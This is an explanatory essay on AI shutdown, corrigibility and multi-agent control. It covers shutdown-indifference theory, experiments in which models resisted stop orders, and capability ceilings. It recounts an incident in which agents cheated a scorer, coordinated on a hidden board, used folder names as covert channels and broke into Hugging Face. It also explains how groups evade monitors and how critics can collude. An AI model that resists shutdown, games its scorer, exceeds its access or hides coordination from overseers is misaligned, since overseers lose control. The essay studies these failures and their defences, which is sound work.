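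A theorem by Thornley shows why it is difficult to build an agent that leaves its shutdown button alone. Imagine an agent that expects an outcome worth 10 if it keeps running and 4 if it shuts down, and a 50% chance that its operator will press the button. If the agent doesn't interfere, it can expect 7. If it can cut the chance of a press to 10%, it can expect 9.4, so it interferes. Rewarding it for accepting shutdown can reverse the problem. If shutdown is worth 12, the agent does better by getting the button pressed. It leaves the button alone only if the two outcomes are worth exactly the same. The theorem applies to any agent with consistent preferences that cares about results and not about whether it has tampered with the button.

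Thorstad answers with the example of his dog, which would generally rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but prefers to drop it once told to. Likewise, an emphatic request to shut down would give an AI agent new evidence that carrying on is dangerous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes would have a further reason to comply. This is a good answer for agents that, like the dog, care about people's wishes, but an agent that gives those wishes no weight learns from the request only that somebody is about to shut it down.

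Thornley's proposed remedy is an agent with gaps in its preferences. Between two runs of the same length, it prefers the one in which it achieves more. Between runs of different lengths, it has no preference, so it has no reason to pay for a longer life or a shorter one. Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents towards this in small grid worlds where they collected coins and could press a button to extend the game. Part of the training target was neutrality, which they measured as

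−Σ P(*l*) log₂ P(*l*),

where P(*l*) is the probability that the agent's run has length *l*. The score is highest when the agent makes every available length equally likely. The other part was usefulness, the share of the coins it could have collected in a run of that length. The agents came close to the best possible score on both.

Thorstad objects that such agents pass up good opportunities. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long game 100, an ordinary agent takes the long game. A neutral agent chooses it half the time and averages 50.5 coins. The loss can be large, though with two lengths to choose from it can't exceed half of what was available. It also arises only where the agent's own choices affect how long it runs. An agent correcting a spreadsheet makes few such choices, while one maintaining its own servers makes many. The size of the loss therefore depends on the job, and the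 coin games are too simple to show how large it would be in real work.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Goldstein and Robinson propose agents whose final goal is to be shut down. Such an agent would not resist shutdown, but it might manipulate people into switching it off, perhaps by frightening them. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is less serious than it sounds, because an agent that gets itself shut down as soon as it becomes dangerous at least fails visibly.

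Even with these designs, a system that is indifferent to shutdown can do a great deal of damage before people notice and decide to stop it.

### What models do when told to stop

Experiments on single models have had mixed results. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown and answered further problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

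The researchers had told the models to finish the problems, but at first hadn't told them that shutdown mattered more. When they added an instruction to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when the instruction said to allow shutdown even if it interrupted the task. It fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else.

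Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, concluded that the models had resisted shutdown because their instructions were ambiguous. When they told three models that allowing shutdown took priority and explained how to allow it, resistance fell to zero. It stayed at zero when they added that a newer model would replace the one being shut down, although a model that valued its own survival should have objected more to being replaced than to being paused. The models also accepted shutdown in a version where it came only after they had finished their task.

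These results are strong evidence against the models having an urge to survive. They are weaker evidence against the control argument, because Russell's coffee robot has no such urge either. It resists being switched off because it has a job to finish, and the models apparently resisted for the same reason. Clear instructions worked because the models gave them more weight than the job. This is encouraging, but it may not last, and developers still have to anticipate which situations need an instruction.

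A much larger test from October 2026 dealt directly with one kind of ambiguity. An agent told to stop mid-task may not know whether the message comes from its operator or from somebody trying to sabotage it. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) therefore gave agents a way to check the digital signature on each request. The researchers inserted a request to stop into records of agents partway through a task and noted the reply. Seven models each faced 150 tasks, with six wordings and ten points of interruption per task, for a total of 63,000 tests.

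Agents failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on a set of software bugs, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. The table gives results for the command-line tasks, for a smaller trial without signatures, and for another where the researchers hid a request to stop in a file or search result that the agent read. Agents should ignore these hidden requests.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Wrongly stopped for a hidden request |
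|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, the models that obeyed their operator most reliably were also among the easiest for a stranger to stop. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored a real request to stop, but it was also fooled by most of the hidden ones. Obeying anyone who asks is a poor kind of corrigibility, because an attacker could use it to halt a hospital's systems. When Fable 5 could check a signature, it stopped every time on these tasks. Much of what looks like resistance is probably doubt about who is asking, as we would expect from Rajamanoharan and Nanda's explanation.

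In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures to shut down (roughly 180 cases out of 21,000) came after the agent had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine, so doubt doesn't explain all of them. Agents often wrote that the task came first or was nearly done. One Kimi agent confirmed a request and then postponed shutdown because it had a finished fix to submit. Another read a budget warning that ended with an order to terminate immediately, and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". A classifier sorted these explanations, and they may not always be the agents' real reasons, but they fit a habit of finishing work better than a wish to survive.

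The failures were also mild. An agent counted as failing if it postponed, refused or kept working after an order to stop. A model that continues for one more step is a nuisance, but it would be dangerous if it also prevented the operator from cutting the power. The tests didn't measure that, since they gave the agent no off switch to attack.

A good score on these tests guarantees little. GPT-5.6-Sol failed to stop in at most 0.3% of tests in each of the three settings, yet agents built on the same model took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody had told those agents to stop, and the tests only measure what a model does after a person has noticed a problem and intervened.

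### Intelligence is not the same as power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) object that the control argument wrongly infers power, the ability to change the world, from intelligence. People have gained most of their power from tools and institutions, with little change in their brains. An AI system that thinks better than anyone still has only the access that people give it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to widen that access gradually, as systems prove reliable in less important work. They recommend methods already used to control other powerful technologies, such as monitoring, audits and permissions no wider than the job requires.

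This argument corrects a mistake. OpenAI's models have begun to solve open problems in mathematics, but that alone doesn't give them control over anything. The argument also fits part of what happened in July, since ordinary good security would have stopped much of the attack.

But OpenAI's agents were good enough at hacking to get into Hugging Face's servers without anyone giving them access. A system that can find security flaws or persuade people can gain power without permission, and much then depends on whether defences improve as quickly as attacks. Competition also pushes organisations to give systems access sooner than they would like. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against the idea that a superintelligence would become unstoppable as soon as somebody switched it on, and weaker once thousands of firms have connected a system to their accounts and machines.

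Drexler objected that superhuman work doesn't require long-term goals. He expected that services could do such work on limited tasks, with a limited budget and a deadline. A service that has until Friday to design a bridge gains little by still running on Saturday. It has no reason to gather power for the distant future, because its task doesn't depend on what happens then.

A deadline removes a system's reason to survive past it, but the system can still have reason to cheat or resist before then. Each of OpenAI's agents had one hacking task and a fixed budget, an assignment about as limited as Drexler's proposal could require, and agents carried out the attack while trying to complete that task. Many of the agents that failed to stop in Biyani and colleagues' tests were also trying to finish a single job. Limited tasks probably make a long campaign against human control less likely, but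 customers will also want agents for work with no natural end, such as running a business.

### A ceiling on capability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed avoiding the problem by limiting how far AI may get ahead of people. The proposal, *People must remain in control of the future* by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, has two principles, which Constantin (2026) sets out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The first is that AI companies should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that a company should have to show it has enough safeguards before it passes each threshold.

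Altman and Brockman write that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The off-switch game shows why this could be so. A robot that wants only what is best for people still stops deferring to them once they err more often than it does. A ceiling on AI capability would keep systems in the range where people can judge their plans well enough for the systems to have reason to defer to them. OpenAI similarly wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

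On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested basing the limit on a language model's loss, which measures how well it predicts the next fragment of text. Models learn this task before any other training. The loss is the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, which is as uncertain as a coin toss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI measures the loss on private code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to resolve open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76, a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1.

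Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one of several measures and thanks OpenAI for publishing figures that help its competitors. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, shares the aim, which he describes as avoiding AI that improves itself without human oversight. He considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after this first stage of training, but thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

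The most important problem with a limit based on loss is that loss leaves out the reinforcement learning that comes after pretraining. The Rupture Brief gives an example from Kaplan's figures. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. A limit based on loss would apply equally to both. Companies that reached it could keep improving their models' capabilities through more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may be the more dangerous path.

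The July attack somewhat supports that warning, because the research model's cheating had increased during later training. A measurement taken before that training would have missed the increase.

Each company also measures loss on its own code, so a figure of 0.76 at OpenAI can't be compared with 0.76 at Anthropic. A shared limit would need a common test or someone trusted to inspect each company's results. Kaplan raises the possibility of outside evaluators working inside the companies. Constantin notes that OpenAI's proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies keep to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Pachocki has since told MIT Technology Review that "we must establish a stopping point".

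Perplexity also measures a single model, so it would be the same whether one copy was working alone or 1,200 copies had found a way to communicate.

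## What changes when that system is a group rather than one machine?

A developer could cap each model's capability and still connect thousands of models. If such a group became as capable as a superintelligent machine, people would have to correct and stop it without a single machine to examine or switch off.

### Patchwork AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any task people routinely do. Most safety research assumes that one company will build it as a single system, which the company can then test and correct. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that general intelligence may instead first appear as a network of narrower agents with complementary skills, none of which is an AGI on its own.

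One example is a financial report. Agent A takes the request and delegates the parts. B searches for news and company filings, C extracts the revenue and profit figures, D writes code to analyse the trends, and A combines the results. If none of the four could have done all of this alone, the ability to produce the report belongs to the network. Agents also need shared standards for finding one another's skills and handing over work, such as the Agent2Agent protocol and the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data. These standards let agents from different companies work together even though nobody designed them as a team.

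The argument is partly that the most capable models are too expensive for most jobs, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough, which creates demand for specialists. The network could gain general ability gradually as skills accumulate, or suddenly if somebody introduces a better orchestrator (the program that decides which agent does what). Either way, there might be no clear moment when the network becomes generally capable.

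Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest watching mainly for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its agents can solve alone, in enough different fields to count as general. Observers could also track the hardest tasks that the best teams complete and how often new combinations of agents produce new kinds of ability. Another sign would be clusters of agents that exchange a lot of data and persist as "intelligence cores".

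All of these are signs of capability and would not show whether the network had a goal of its own. The main sign also depends on what the agents can do alone, which has changed quickly.

### When one agent can do a week's work

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. Tomašev and colleagues assumed that most models had a horizon of less than three hours on software tasks. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a wide margin of error (5.3 to 66 hours). METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish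 tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year.

This weakens the claim that general ability will appear in a network first, since much of the support for that claim came from the weakness of single agents. A single system may now develop general ability before any network does. The argument from cost still holds, because even a highly capable agent may be an expensive way to do routine work such as sorting invoices. A lone agent also has only its own access to tools and data, and can read only a limited amount of text at once.

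Single agents remain weaker at judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Adding more agents with the same weakness may not help much, but a network could hire people for that work. Tomašev and colleagues would still call the network a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it set its own objectives and gave human experts only narrow pieces of the work.

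Progress in single agents also changes the likely makeup of a network. If one general model can do most jobs, the easiest way to build a large team may be to run thousands of copies of it with different tasks and tools. Nearly all the agents in the July attack were copies of one model, so it looked more like this than like a group of different specialized models.

### Forty-five agents looking for bugs

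In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that gives some idea of how much a group adds. It gave 45 agents the same instruction, to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they shared a forum where they could coordinate and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran agents that worked separately, each on an assigned part of the code. The table gives the results for the model Mythos Preview. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes.

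| | Separate agents | Coordinated group |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 21 | 266 |
| Tokens used | 6.5 million | 27 million |
| Tokens per flaw | about 310,000 | about 100,000 |

The group found almost 13 times as many flaws as the separate agents with about four times the tokens, but it also searched more code. Roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the core directories where Anthropic had confined the separate agents. Within those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. The freedom to search elsewhere therefore explains much of the group's advantage. To isolate the effect of coordination, Anthropic would have to give 45 agents the same freedom and budget but no forum.

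The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so the group missed 9 of the 21 that the separate agents found. The group's agents also built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw, although they had all started with the same instruction. Copies of one model can develop some of the complementary skills that the patchwork hypothesis predicts for different models.

Anderson thinks coordination helps more in a real attack than in a search for bugs. A bug is often in one piece of code, where a lone agent can find it. An attacker may need to combine several weaknesses before the defenders respond, and a group can try more combinations in the same time.

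In July, a lone agent could not have found out how the scorer ran, because submitting an answer ended the agent's run. According to METR, one agent, with help from at least half a dozen others, left behind a script that posted the beginning of the scorer's command to the message board, where the others could read it.

### A goal that no single model contains

If a single machine has a goal, its developers can look for that goal in its weights or memory and try to remove it by retraining the machine or erasing the memory. This is hard, but they know which machine to work on. In the shop whose three customer-service agents learned to keep refunds rare, an engineer who examined all three models would find no goal about refunds. Retraining one of them might not help, because the other two would still gain from avoiding refunds.

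A shared goal is easier to find because individual members hold it. But it may exist only in text they have read since deployment, in which case a developer who examined the weights before deployment would not find it. In July, for example, the plan to break into Hugging Face developed on the message board.

Anderson concludes that a group can lack the safety properties of its members. He cites work by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. He also cites Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, who show that a group of agents may not be corrigible even if each agent is.

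Delegation is one way this could happen. Suppose A passes half of its job to B, which another company runs and which takes orders only from A. When A's operator tells A to stop, it does, but B keeps working because the only agent that could tell it to stop is no longer running. Half of the job continues even though both agents have obeyed every order they received.

### When the members change

A company can keep its strategy after everyone who devised it has left, because it is written down and new staff learn it. A group of AI agents can also keep a strategy as its members change, and its members can change much faster. Tomašev and colleagues note that operators may delete, restart or copy agents, and that agents may create others to act for them, so it can be hard to tell which agent is which.

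Whether an aim survives in a group depends on how often its holders pass it on. Suppose 100 agents hold an aim, and each passes it to an average of 0.9 newcomers before being replaced. After 20 rounds of replacement, about 12 agents will hold it. If each passes it to 1.1 newcomers instead, about 670 will. Replacing agents therefore removes the aim only if each holder passes it to fewer than one newcomer on average. Written notes make the aim harder to remove, because a newcomer can pick it up from them after every earlier holder has gone.

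Anderson argues that removing groups can also select for the most persistent ones. His example is the message board that came back after OpenAI erased it, but this is weak evidence because the agent that started the new board didn't know there had been an earlier one.

The mass stoppage of 12 July is better evidence of how losing members affects a group. Once the main coordinators were gone, work on the Hugging Face attack dropped sharply. METR attributes the drop partly to the lost agents and partly to the lack of useful results. But by the next day, the remaining agents had resumed attacking the service that hosted their board and had obtained administrator credentials for it. Losing the coordinators seems to have weakened one project without ending the search for more access.

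### Who is responsible, and who can see it?

The four agents in the financial example could belong to four different companies. If B took figures from a badly secured server, C would extract numbers from the file it received, D would analyse them, and A would deliver a report based on stolen data. The companies that own A, C and D would find nothing unusual in their own agents' records. B's company could answer that B had only followed a vague instruction from A to find better figures.

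Tomašev and colleagues see a precedent in corporate law, which can hold a firm liable as a single entity instead of its individual employees. But a firm has a registration, assets and directors. A newly formed network may have none of these, and a court would first have to decide who belonged to it. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) derives an impossibility result for governing collectives of people and AI agents in which each participant may see only part of the activity. The result holds even if the people are perfectly rational.

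Limited visibility also makes a group's goal harder to notice. Suppose 1,000 agents belong to 20 operators, and one agent at each operator starts copying its notes to the same outside website. Each operator sees one odd agent, which looks like a fault. Only someone who could see all 20 odd agents would suspect a common aim.

Even a company that runs every agent can miss the pattern. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group known as GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage. As Anderson recounts, the hackers had Claude divide the campaign into harmless-looking tasks and then gave these to other copies of Claude, and Anthropic's monitoring failed. People set that goal, so it was not emergent. But if agents divided up an emergent goal in the same way, it would be just as hard to detect by examining one task at a time.

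### Stopping a thousand agents

The off-switch game has one robot and one person, so a robot that defers to her settles the matter. In a group, the agents that defer may leave others running. Suppose an operator orders 1,000 agents to stop, and each obeys with a probability of 0.999, independently of the rest. The probability that all of them stop is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

With 100 agents, the chance that all of them stop would be 90%, and with 10,000 it would be about 1 in 22,000. To be 99% sure of stopping all 1,000, the operator would need agents that disobey only about once in 100,000 orders. Real agents are less reliable. On the command-line tasks that Biyani and colleagues used, GPT-5.6-Sol failed to stop in 0.3% of tests. At that rate, all 1,000 agents would stop only about 5% of the time.

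One agent that keeps running after the others stop may do little harm, especially if it is only finishing a task. The risk is much greater if it can restart the others or use the group's notes to recruit new members. The operator may be able to end the agents' processes without their cooperation, as long as they all run on machines the operator controls.

The calculation assumes that the agents respond independently, but copies of one model may not. In every row of the table below, an agent obeys 99.9% of the time on average, and the rows differ only in how the agents' responses are related.

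| How the agents respond | Chance that all 1,000 stop | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 37% | Usually one or two continue |
| All in the same way | 99.9% | All 1,000 continue |
| All obey, except that 1% of orders confuse the model and each copy then ignores them 10% of the time | 99% | About 100 continue |
| The group always keeps one member on watch | 0% | Exactly one continues |

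Similar agents are more likely to all obey an order to stop, but when they fail, more of them fail together. If 1,000 agents act independently, there is practically no chance that all of them will ignore the order. If they always respond alike, they will all ignore one order in 1,000. Division of labour can have the opposite effect, since a group that always keeps an agent on watch never stops completely. An operator who tested the agents one at a time would measure 99.9% obedience in every case and so could not tell them apart.

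Anthropic's experiments suggest that copies of a model often respond alike. In a repeated game where agents could cooperate or betray one another, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment. Anderson warns of "sudden turns", in which many agents start to misbehave together because they have read the same message or encountered the same feature of a shared codebase. An agent that obeys 99.9% of the time when alone may also obey less often once it sees its peers disobeying.

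### Why a group may be easier to control

Working together is difficult, which limits what a group can do against people. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. As the groups got larger, a smaller share of their code changes made it into the finished program. In the 80-agent groups, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each proposed around 900 changes or more but completed few of them. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this mainly by rarely editing one another's files. All the games were bad, whether the agents organised themselves or had a designated chief executive.

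Agents also have trouble pooling what they know. In another Anthropic experiment, four agents had to choose between two options, such as which candidate to hire. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also knew something the others did not. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups on other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. So for now, a group that splits up a problem can be less capable than a single agent. These problems are shrinking, though. Sonnet 5, the most recent model in the game experiment, shared files and completed most of its changes.

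A group that plots against people also risks exposure by its own members. If each of 1,000 agents independently had a 0.5% chance of reporting a plot, the chance of at least one report would be over 99%. In July, however, METR's search of about 1,300 transcripts found no agent that alerted a person. If each agent had independently had a 0.25% chance of doing so, the chance of finding no reports would have been only about 4%. So either these agents were extremely unlikely to report, or their silence had common causes, such as shared training and the lack of an obvious person to tell. They are also a poor sample of agents in general, because most had found the board while looking for a way to cheat.

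People can read the messages between agents and block them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a multi-agent system may be a "more governable substrate" than a single AGI, because regulating visible interactions could be easier than aligning a hidden thought process. The end of the Hugging Face attack partly supports this. When the company revoked the stolen credentials, one agent posted on the board that its line of attack no longer worked, and another decided to wait until its access came back.

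But messages protect people only if somebody reads them in time, and METR read these weeks later. The board contained about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, and the investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of AI analysis to make sense of them. They could decode about three-quarters of the files they identified. Some agents had also exchanged files through outside services, and those files would not appear in OpenAI's copy of the board.

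### Can the agents check one another?

Drexler argued in 2019 that people could get trustworthy answers from systems they don't trust by making those systems check one another. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, an essay that reprints the argument, proposes that competing models suggest plans and that people choose between them with advice from other models. Specialised agents would then carry out the chosen plan in steps while separate systems monitor them.

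How well this works depends on how different the critics are. Suppose five critics review a plan, and each would miss a bad plan one time in five. If their errors are independent, all five will miss a bad plan about one time in 3,000. If they are copies that always judge alike, all five will miss it one time in five, the same rate as a single critic.

Critics could also let a bad plan through on purpose. According to Drexler, collusion is easier when there are few actors, when they are similar and can talk freely, when they deal with one another repeatedly, and when it can succeed without everyone's participation. Designers can give a system of critics the opposite features. The July agents were numerous, but they met nearly all the other conditions. Most were copies of one model, they could write to anyone on the board, and the attack went ahead even though some refused to join. The incident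 therefore doesn't refute Drexler, but it shows that designers can't take limited communication for granted, since OpenAI had meant to keep those agents apart.

Checking also may not prevent deliberate violations. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), which studies the OpenAI incidents, points out that an agent can have its facts right, verify every partner's identity and still knowingly do what it was not permitted to do.

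The usual reply to Drexler is that very capable systems will see that they can all gain by cooperating against their overseers, whatever roles people give them. Suppose each of five critics can earn a reward of 10 for exposing a bad plan, but the planner promises each of them 15 if nobody speaks up. A critic gains by staying silent only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that the other four will stay silent too. If it thinks each of them has an independent 90% chance of staying silent, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so exposing the plan is slightly better. At 95% each, the chance is about 81%, so staying silent is better.

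Drexler's conditions keep that confidence low, because critics with different training and no contact have little reason to rely on one another. The objection gets stronger as systems get better at predicting what others will do. Language models running rival firms have already kept prices high just by watching one another's prices, so banning messages between critics will not be enough if they can still observe one another's past behavior.

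## How can a harmful group goal be prevented, noticed or stopped?

Besides limiting messages, people can test groups before releasing them, design them so that a harmful goal can't spread easily, and watch them while they run.

### Testing groups before deployment

A good test of a group waits until its behavior has settled, then blocks the route it is taking to see whether it finds another. The test also runs each agent alone for comparison.

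Nobody can test every possible group of agents. Twenty kinds of agent make 190 pairs, 1,140 triples, and over a million groups of all sizes. Each group also needs many runs. If a triple misbehaves in one run out of 100, testers need 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it, or about 341,000 runs to cover all the triples. These figures don't account for how many copies of each kind take part. De Marzo and colleagues found that most models could reach agreement only below a certain group size, so a test with 30 agents may not predict what 1,000 will do.

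Testers therefore have to choose which groups to test. The most likely candidates are groups that will actually interact, especially large numbers of copies of one model with access to something valuable. Developers have published few such tests so far. Anderson looked through system cards, the safety reports that companies release with their models, and found only one group test apart from some basic tests of group capability for Anthropic's Opus 5. This was Vending Bench Arena, in which agents compete to make money. Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic blamed Claude's business training and the training that taught it to resist hostile agents. When Anthropic left both out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. This is encouraging, because a group test revealed a problem that the developer could then fix.

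A test can still leave out the feature that matters. A trial of OpenAI's July agents without the shared software service would probably have shown nothing unusual.

### Keeping agents apart

Agents that cannot communicate cannot pass on an aim, but it is hard to find every channel between them, because anything that one agent can change and another can see may carry messages. Before July, OpenAI's agents all used one login for the software service and left notes for one another in its files. After the crash of 4 July, OpenAI removed the shared login from new work and blocked the weaknesses it knew about, but four days after the crash, agents were writing their messages in folder names.

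Complete separation is also useless for agents that have to work together. Tomašev and colleagues suggest compartments instead. For example, an agent that runs code would have to go through a slow gateway that somebody monitors to call an agent with access to private data.

Designers can also restrict what agents send each other. Reid and colleagues recommend forms with fixed fields instead of free text. In their example, a contractor asks a company's chatbot for a flight to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request on in a sentence. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. On a form, the empty "departure airport" field would have made the agent stop and ask. These forms are meant to prevent misunderstandings, but they also make it harder for one agent to recruit another. Agents can still hide a message in almost any field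 that accepts text, as with the folder names.

If attempts to keep agents separate fail, identifying them helps. Tomašev and colleagues want every agent, including those created by other agents, to have a cryptographic ID traceable to its legal owner. An operator could then trace an instruction and cut off its sender. But an ID proves only who sent a message, not that the sender had the authority to give orders. A rogue group can also use IDs, as the July agents did when they began signing messages to protect their own coordination.

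Limiting shared memory can weaken a harmful goal that persists through agents' notes. In Cahyono's small trial, agents that could remember only five episodes stopped colluding once the rewarded episodes had dropped out of memory. Operators could make notes expire, or mark those that somebody has verified, as Reid and colleagues suggest. But expiry also removes good advice, which can help prevent harm. In Vaid's teams, early warnings from honest agents reduced cheating.

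### Changing what pays

If an incentive produces the harmful behaviour, changing the incentive may be simpler than policing the agents. Once Cahyono's colluding agents could send each other complete logs, they no longer had their original reason for taking the shortcut, and they almost never accepted faulty work.

Tomašev and colleagues propose fees for actions that burden everyone else. An agent would pay a high fee for filling a shared database with text that is 95% redundant, and a low fee for adding something new. A small charge per request would also deter the flooding that Anthropic saw in its bandwidth experiment. At a tenth of a cent each, 2.4 million requests would cost $2,400, while a single request would cost almost nothing.

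Whoever sets these fees often won't know in advance how much harm an action will do. Safety checks also make agents slower and more expensive, so customers may prefer agents that skip them. Tomašev and colleagues hope that customers will pay extra for certified agents, which seems plausible for a bank but less so for somebody who wants a cheap flight.

### Using different models

A group of different models is less likely to make the same mistake at once, but the models are less independent than they look. Reid and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues on more than 350 language models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with three equally tempting wrong answers, two independent models that were both wrong would give the same answer a third of the time.

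Variety can also make a group more capable by giving it complementary skills, which the patchwork AGI hypothesis relies on. It is most clearly useful when the agents that check the work differ from those that do it. Anderson argues that monitors should always be different models from the ones they watch, preferably from a different family.

### Watching the whole network

Most monitoring examines one agent's record at a time. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues which found that this fails when agents divide a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. A network monitor also examines the connections between agents. It might flag 20 agents that start writing to one website, a group of sellers whose prices move together, or a few agents that take over most of the computing power.

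Such a monitor has many more things to check, since a thousand agents form 499,500 pairs. If it wrongly flagged one innocent pair in 1,000, it would raise about 500 false alarms. Agents may also learn to stay just below a known threshold, so Tomašev and colleagues want the thresholds hidden and changeable. Anderson adds that it isn't enough for developers to add an AI grader that penalises bad behaviour in training. If the behaviour still earns a high reward, agents have reason to do it less visibly.

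### Automatic halts and reports

Agents can do damage before a person has read the first alert. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites as a warning the 2010 flash crash, a sudden collapse in share prices that automated trading is thought to have set off. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes a smaller accident in 2011, when two booksellers' pricing programs kept adjusting to each other's prices until an out-of-print biology book was priced at nearly $23.7 million.

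A circuit breaker is a rule that slows or stops activity when a measurement crosses a limit. The biology book's price would have triggered a limit of $1,000. For groups of agents, Tomašev and colleagues propose steps ranging from higher fees for a few very active agents to a pause of all inessential activity. People would then examine the cause before anything resumed. A halt also has to stop work that agents have delegated to others, which requires a record of every delegation. It has to cover what the agents leave behind as well, because later agents can use it, as they did on 19 July.

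Automatic halts do little against a group that misbehaves slowly. Halts that are too sensitive interrupt honest work, and a competitor could trigger them on purpose.

An agent may notice trouble before any monitor does. In July, the few agents that considered alerting a person didn't, partly because they saw no easy way to do so. Developers could give every agent a reporting tool, state that using it is part of the job, and make sure a person reads the reports. They could also give agents credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. OpenAI lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes of the incident.

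One of Vaid's experiments supports the measure, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time. But the models that most need watching may be the least likely to report, and a true report could be missed among many mistaken ones.

### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues combine many of these measures in four layers, because they expect each measure to fail sometimes.

| Layer | Main measures | How it can fail |
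|---|---|---|
| Market design | Separation from outside systems, identities, fees, reputations, deposits | Every useful connection to the outside is also a way out |
| Baseline agent safety | Minimum standards for each agent, such as accepting shutdown and resisting malicious prompts | Safe agents can form an unsafe group |
| Monitoring and oversight | Live tracking of the network, trained human overseers, simulated attacks | Agents overload the overseers or stay below the thresholds |
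| Regulation | Liability, technical standards, insurance, limits on concentrated power, international agreements | Powerful interests, or the agents themselves, capture the enforcers |

Before an agent takes on a risky task, its owner pays a refundable deposit into an account. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or carelessly, the money goes to the injured party or an insurance pool.

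How well the four layers work together depends on whether they fail independently. If each layer misses one harmful plan in ten, independently of the others, all four will miss one in 10,000. But suppose one plan in 100 gets past every layer for a common reason, perhaps because the same model runs the monitor, judges the deposits and advises the human overseers. The combined failure rate is then about one in 100, however good the layers are otherwise. Tomašev and colleagues state that the layers need to fail independently, and they acknowledge that many of the measures still need development. Nobody has yet shown that the four layers work together.

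### Sandboxed economies

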